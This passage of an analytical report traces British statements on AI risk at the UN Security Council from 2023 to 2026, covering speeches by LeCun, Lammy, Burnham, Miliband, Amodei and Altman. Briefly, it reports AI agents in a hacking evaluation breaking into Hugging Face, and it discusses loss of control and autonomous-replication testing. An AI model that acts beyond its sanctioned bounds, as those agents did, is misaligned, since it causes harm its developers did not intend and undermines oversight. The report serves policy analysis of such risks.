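Woodward also wanted the Council to work more closely with scientists and to include scientific analysis in its reports and briefings. She did not mention the International Scientific Report, although it was an obvious example and its interim edition had come out five months earlier.

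James Kariuki spoke for Britain on 19 December, when the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, chaired the Council's second formal meeting on AI. The subject this time was AI itself, so Kariuki could have returned to the British argument of 2023. He gave the dangers one sentence, less specific than even Cleverly's remarks, saying that AI "brings risks that could escalate conflicts and cause harm".

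The rest of his statement, which the UK government published that day, covered the uses of AI and how to share them. British officials were writing a paper on AI in peacekeeping at the request of the UN's peacekeeping department. Britain had given £58 million for AI research laboratories in six African countries. It had been among the first to sign the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. He wanted to "narrow digital divides", which brought Britain closer to what developing countries had asked for in the Council and in the Compact talks.

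Kariuki also mentioned that British scientists had won two Nobel Prizes that year for work on AI. He must have meant Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis. Both had signed the statement on extinction that Dowden read to the General Assembly, but Kariuki mentioned only the prizes.

The change of government does not explain all of this, because Britain's focus on disinformation in the Council began under Sunak. At the informal meeting of December 2023, seven weeks after Bletchley, Woodifield, in *We must continue to work together to ensure safe and responsible AI*, told Council members that disinformation had been a common concern at Cleverly's meeting. That was accurate, and it was also the least disputed point about that meeting. The people speaking for Britain in New York had hardly changed either, since Woodward and Kariuki had presented the British plan for AI in the Council in 2023. But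 they lacked a minister who had come to talk about frontier AI, and without one, diplomats probably tend towards whatever other members already accept.

### What the Council heard about control in December 2024

In July 2023 Yi Zeng had warned the Security Council of human extinction. In December 2024 the briefer who addressed the long term, Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, told members the opposite.

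Yann LeCun, whose name appears as "Jan Laakmann" in the UN's speech-recognition transcript, said that current AI systems do not understand the physical world, have no lasting memory and cannot really reason or plan. He said there was no evidence that they posed an existential risk. He expected AI to match and then surpass human intellect, probably within a decade or two, but said those systems would "do our bidding and remain under our control" because guardrails would shape their behaviour much as inviolable laws would shape people's.

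LeCun's comparison assumes an answer to a question that alignment researchers are still studying. People break laws, and nobody in 2024 knew how to give a very capable system rules it could not break or misread. He may be right that somebody will learn how, but this was a prediction, and Council members had no way to judge whether it was more reliable than Zeng's.

He also asked governments to make sure regulation did not hinder free and open models, which delegates at Bletchley had mostly distrusted. Kariuki called both briefers "insightful" but did not respond to the argument, although he could have answered it with Dowden's remark about insurance.

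Guterres had told the Bletchley summit that people could lose control of AI. In December he spoke mainly about human control over weapons, which he said AI was eroding, and warned that no algorithm should decide humanity's fate. He also asked governments to quickly set up the UN Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue they had promised in the Compact. The other briefer, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, named biased algorithms, disinformation and the misuse of autonomous systems as the risks researchers had identified so far.

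Blinken concentrated on misuse by hackers and repressive governments. He added that an algorithm in a weapons system might malfunction and start a conflict. This went slightly further than the American statement of 2023, but it concerned a faulty weapon, not a system that people could no longer stop.

Japan's ambassador, Yamazaki (2024), said in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador YAMAZAKI Kazuyuki* that AI could "pose a threat to humanity", depending on how people used it. His minister had told the Council seventeen months earlier that humans could and should control AI. Malta's Frazier (2024), in *Security Council briefing on Artificial Intelligence*, asked for clear principles and international governance, with ethical oversight to protect human dignity. Guyana's Rodrigues-Birkett began *Statement delivered by Her Excellency Ambassador Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett* by discussing AI's potential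 and arguing that decisions should be based on evidence.

Nothing in these speeches suggests that support for Britain's 2023 concern had grown. In July 2023 two members, China and Mozambique, raised the risk of losing control of AI without help from the British chair. By December 2024 Britain had stopped asking about it, and the most prominent speaker on the subject was a scientist who thought it would not happen.

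### A new name for the institute, and Lammy's superintelligence

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said the new name reflected its focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

"Security" usually means protection against people who intend harm, so the institute's name suits misuse better than misalignment. Its work did not narrow to match. In April 2025 its researchers published *RepliBench*, a set of tests for autonomous replication, one of the abilities that officials had connected with loss of control in 2023. Foreign diplomats would have known the institute's name but probably not the tests.

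David Lammy, by then deputy prime minister, spoke at the Council's next debate on AI on 24 September 2025. In his speech, *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*, he reminded members that Britain had first brought AI to the Council two years before, and said that "superintelligence is on the horizon". Lammy made this forecast himself, whereas Dowden had attributed such forecasts to the companies.

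Lammy described the coming systems as "able to operate, coordinate, and act on our behalf". By saying "on our behalf", he assumed away the problem Dowden had named, that AI might not do what people want. If ministers could count on AI to do so, the main remaining danger would be the people giving the orders. The dangers Lammy then listed fit this view. Malign actors might gain access to new chemical and biological weapons, disinformation would spread, and chatbots might stir up conflict. He also feared miscalculation and unintended escalation between states, which can happen without anyone meaning harm, even if AI systems do as they are told.

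Lammy's remedy was resilience, which he defined as "learning how to use these tools and embedding them safely in society". This is sensible for disinformation or cyberattacks, since some attacks will succeed and a country has to recover from them, but it is a poor remedy for loss of control. People can recover from a system's mistake only if they can still correct the system. Embedding AI throughout society is also how the gradual loss of control described in the British discussion paper would begin.

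Lammy brought back two parts of the Bletchley agenda that the diplomats had left out. He said that the AI Security Institute had more dedicated researchers than any comparable body, and he promoted Yoshua Bengio's report, now called the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio was one of that day's briefers. Lammy did not mention the warning that had justified both projects in 2023.

On 31 December 2025 four Council members issued a joint statement on AI and international security. Slovenia, which was about to leave the Council, started it, and Denmark, France and Greece supported it, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. Britain was not among them, perhaps only because all four are members of the European Union. They recognised the risks of irresponsible use of AI, a description close to Kariuki's.

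### The UN Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, creating the two bodies that governments had promised in the Global Digital Compact. The UN Scientific Panel has forty members who serve as individuals, a simpler structure than the two tiers the co-facilitators had first suggested. It reviews existing research and produces a yearly summary that may inform policy but not prescribe it. Governments discuss the results at the Global Dialogue, which was to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and in New York in 2027. Neither body covers military AI.

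These limits are almost the same as the ones Britain had set for its own report. Bengio, who still leads the report that Britain commissioned, also co-chairs the UN Scientific Panel, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

His double role makes it less likely that the report and the panel will contradict each other. It does not settle which one a government should rely on, or why Britain should keep paying for a separate report, and British ministers have not explained either point to the Council. Lammy spoke a month after the Assembly created the panel but promoted only the report. A year later, Ed Miliband mentioned neither the report nor the panel.

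Guterres has described the UN bodies more favourably. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that he told the Council in November 2026 that the panel gives all countries the same evidence and the Dialogue gives each a voice in governing AI. The British report could not give every country such a voice, and most governments had no part in writing it.

### Andy Burnham at the General Assembly

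British ministers sounded more alarmed by the summer of 2026. In July, Yvette Cooper, then foreign secretary, called AI the greatest security challenge of the next decade, according to The National's *AI poses greatest security challenge of next decade, UK’s Cooper warns* (2026). She urged countries to cooperate before the technology fell into the wrong hands, so she still saw the danger as misuse.

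Britain had a new prime minister by September. In *PM speech at UNGA*, delivered to the General Assembly on 22 September, Burnham (2026) gave more attention to frontier AI than Kariuki or Woodward had, though less than Dowden. He began with Russian disinformation, which he said AI would multiply, and announced a national centre to detect and disrupt it. He then called frontier AI one of the most significant challenges and opportunities of the age and said "we must heed" the warnings about it. He did not say in that passage what the warnings were.

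Dowden had said that companies must not mark their own homework. Burnham made the broader claim that elected governments have to take the fundamental decisions about the technology. He also worried about workers, recalling that the industrial revolution began in northern England and that things there "got a lot worse before they got better". He put jobs close to the centre of his agenda, whereas Sunak's government had kept them off the agenda at Bletchley.

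His main announcement was that AI would be central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Britain would work towards "a single set of global principles and standards" to give governments access to what companies are building and make sure development is safe. He cited the response to the 2008 financial crisis as a model, when G20 governments agreed principles that each then applied at home in its own way.

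The comparison with 2008 partly suits the UK, which has disliked new structures since 2023, because governments then acted together without creating a world regulator. But if each government applies a single standard as it sees fit, the result can be twenty different standards. The G20's leaders also first met in November 2008, after the banks had begun to fail, and Dowden had wanted to avoid that order of events with AI.

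Like Dowden, Burnham used the General Assembly to announce that Britain would pursue the work in another forum. The G20 is better than Bletchley for reaching the countries that build AI or resist Western rules for it, since China, Russia, India and Brazil are all members. But most UN members don't belong to the G20. Mozambique, for example, would be represented only through the African Union.

Burnham presented Britain as an "honest broker", close to the United States but on working terms with China. That same Tuesday, Arab News reported, President Trump told the Assembly that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. Britain's proposal for shared standards remains viable only if Washington does not consider it such a scheme.

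### The briefing by Altman and Amodei

The next day France chaired a Council briefing by the heads of three AI companies (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face) and Bengio. *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reported that Amodei named two main risks of global concern, misuse of AI models and loss of control over them. The British government had organised the Bletchley summit under the same two headings.

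He asked the Council for narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also wanted evaluation methods that keep up with the technology, and common global standards for testing models for both risks. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) adds that he wanted an international system for reporting serious incidents. He said Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each release safe, but that no single company could manage the risks. His colleague Jack Clark had argued for testing in the same chamber in 2023.

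Altman warned that AI systems might come to "make decisions that people no longer understand or control". He admitted that some of what people in his industry say sounds like the plot of a bad science-fiction film. Dowden had tried to answer the same criticism three years earlier.

By 2026 the companies had stronger evidence than forecasts. In July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI concluded in its technical report on the incident that the attackers were probably its own agents, which it had been running in a hacking evaluation. People regained control, so the incident fell far short of the catastrophe that British officials had called hypothetical in 2023. But it showed members that AI systems could do serious harm that their developer had not intended.

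Delangue, whose company was the victim, instead thought the biggest risk was that a few companies and countries would hold powerful AI while everyone else went without, and he defended open models as a remedy. He also objected to "anthropomorphic framing and sci-fi imagery", which he said frightened the public and led to bad decisions. His company's use of AI to defend itself is fair evidence that defenders benefit from access to good models, but it does not show that they would win against a more capable attacker.

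Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, replied for Britain. His speech, published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office as *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), contains the firmest endorsement of AI developers' warnings that any British minister had given the Council. He said the technology's founders feared the harm it could do and were telling governments not to leave them to prevent disaster alone. "We cannot ignore them", he said, "because they are right."

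Miliband did not say which harm he meant. Amodei had just named two, but Miliband was specific only about misuse, for which he said countries must prepare "even if we test every model". He did not say that people might lose control of AI, though the Council could infer from his general agreement that he believed it. Dowden had named that danger in the General Assembly three years earlier, but a British minister had again left it to others to describe.

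His three priorities were safety, transparency and resilience. Under safety, he asked for rigorous testing of frontier models and "a system of assurance" around their development, so that governments could establish that the models can be trusted. Under transparency, he wanted governments to be able to see what companies are doing, and noted that the leading companies had already promised such transparency. This was the first of the four post-election statements in which Britain asked the Council to take state testing seriously, and Britain offered the AI Security Institute as proof that a government could do it.

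Like Dowden, Miliband did not say what should happen to a model that fails. He also did not mention the law his party had promised in 2024, and the visibility he welcomed depended on the companies' own offer to provide it. Amodei had gone further than Miliband on this point by promising to slow down if safety required it. In 2023, Dowden had not expected companies to show such restraint.

The members differed mostly over who should act. Jean-Noël Barrot of France wanted an international framework to regulate AI, and China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulation, emergency mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, opposed a global regulator and preferred governments to build their own expertise and share good practice. Miliband's proposals fall between these positions because they need common standards, which is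 more than Kratsios offered, but no new body with power over states.

China remained the permanent member that spoke most clearly about keeping AI under human control. The day after the briefing, Xi Jinping said at the White House that China and the United States both had a responsibility to do so. As in 2023, his statement did not depend on a British text.

### Since the briefing

In October 2026, Chris Elmore, a junior foreign minister, used some of Miliband's vocabulary to discuss shipping at a Council meeting on maritime security. He asked for "rigorous testing and assurance" of new technologies at sea and for stronger cyber defences, according to Newsroom America's summary, *UK Sets Out Three Priorities for Emerging Technologies in Maritime Security* (2026). He was talking about uncrewed vessels and weapons, which need testing for reasons that have little to do with frontier AI.

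On 24 November Guterres's requests to the Council were much closer to the British programme. Xinhua reported that he wanted governments to agree on common baselines for frontier AI systems and common methods of evaluating and verifying their risks. He also called for independent oversight under a multilateral framework, and for AI companies to be held accountable as makers of aircraft and medicines already are. In the same speech he repeated his call for a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons. The summary in Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) quotes his remark that "killer robots must have no place in our future."
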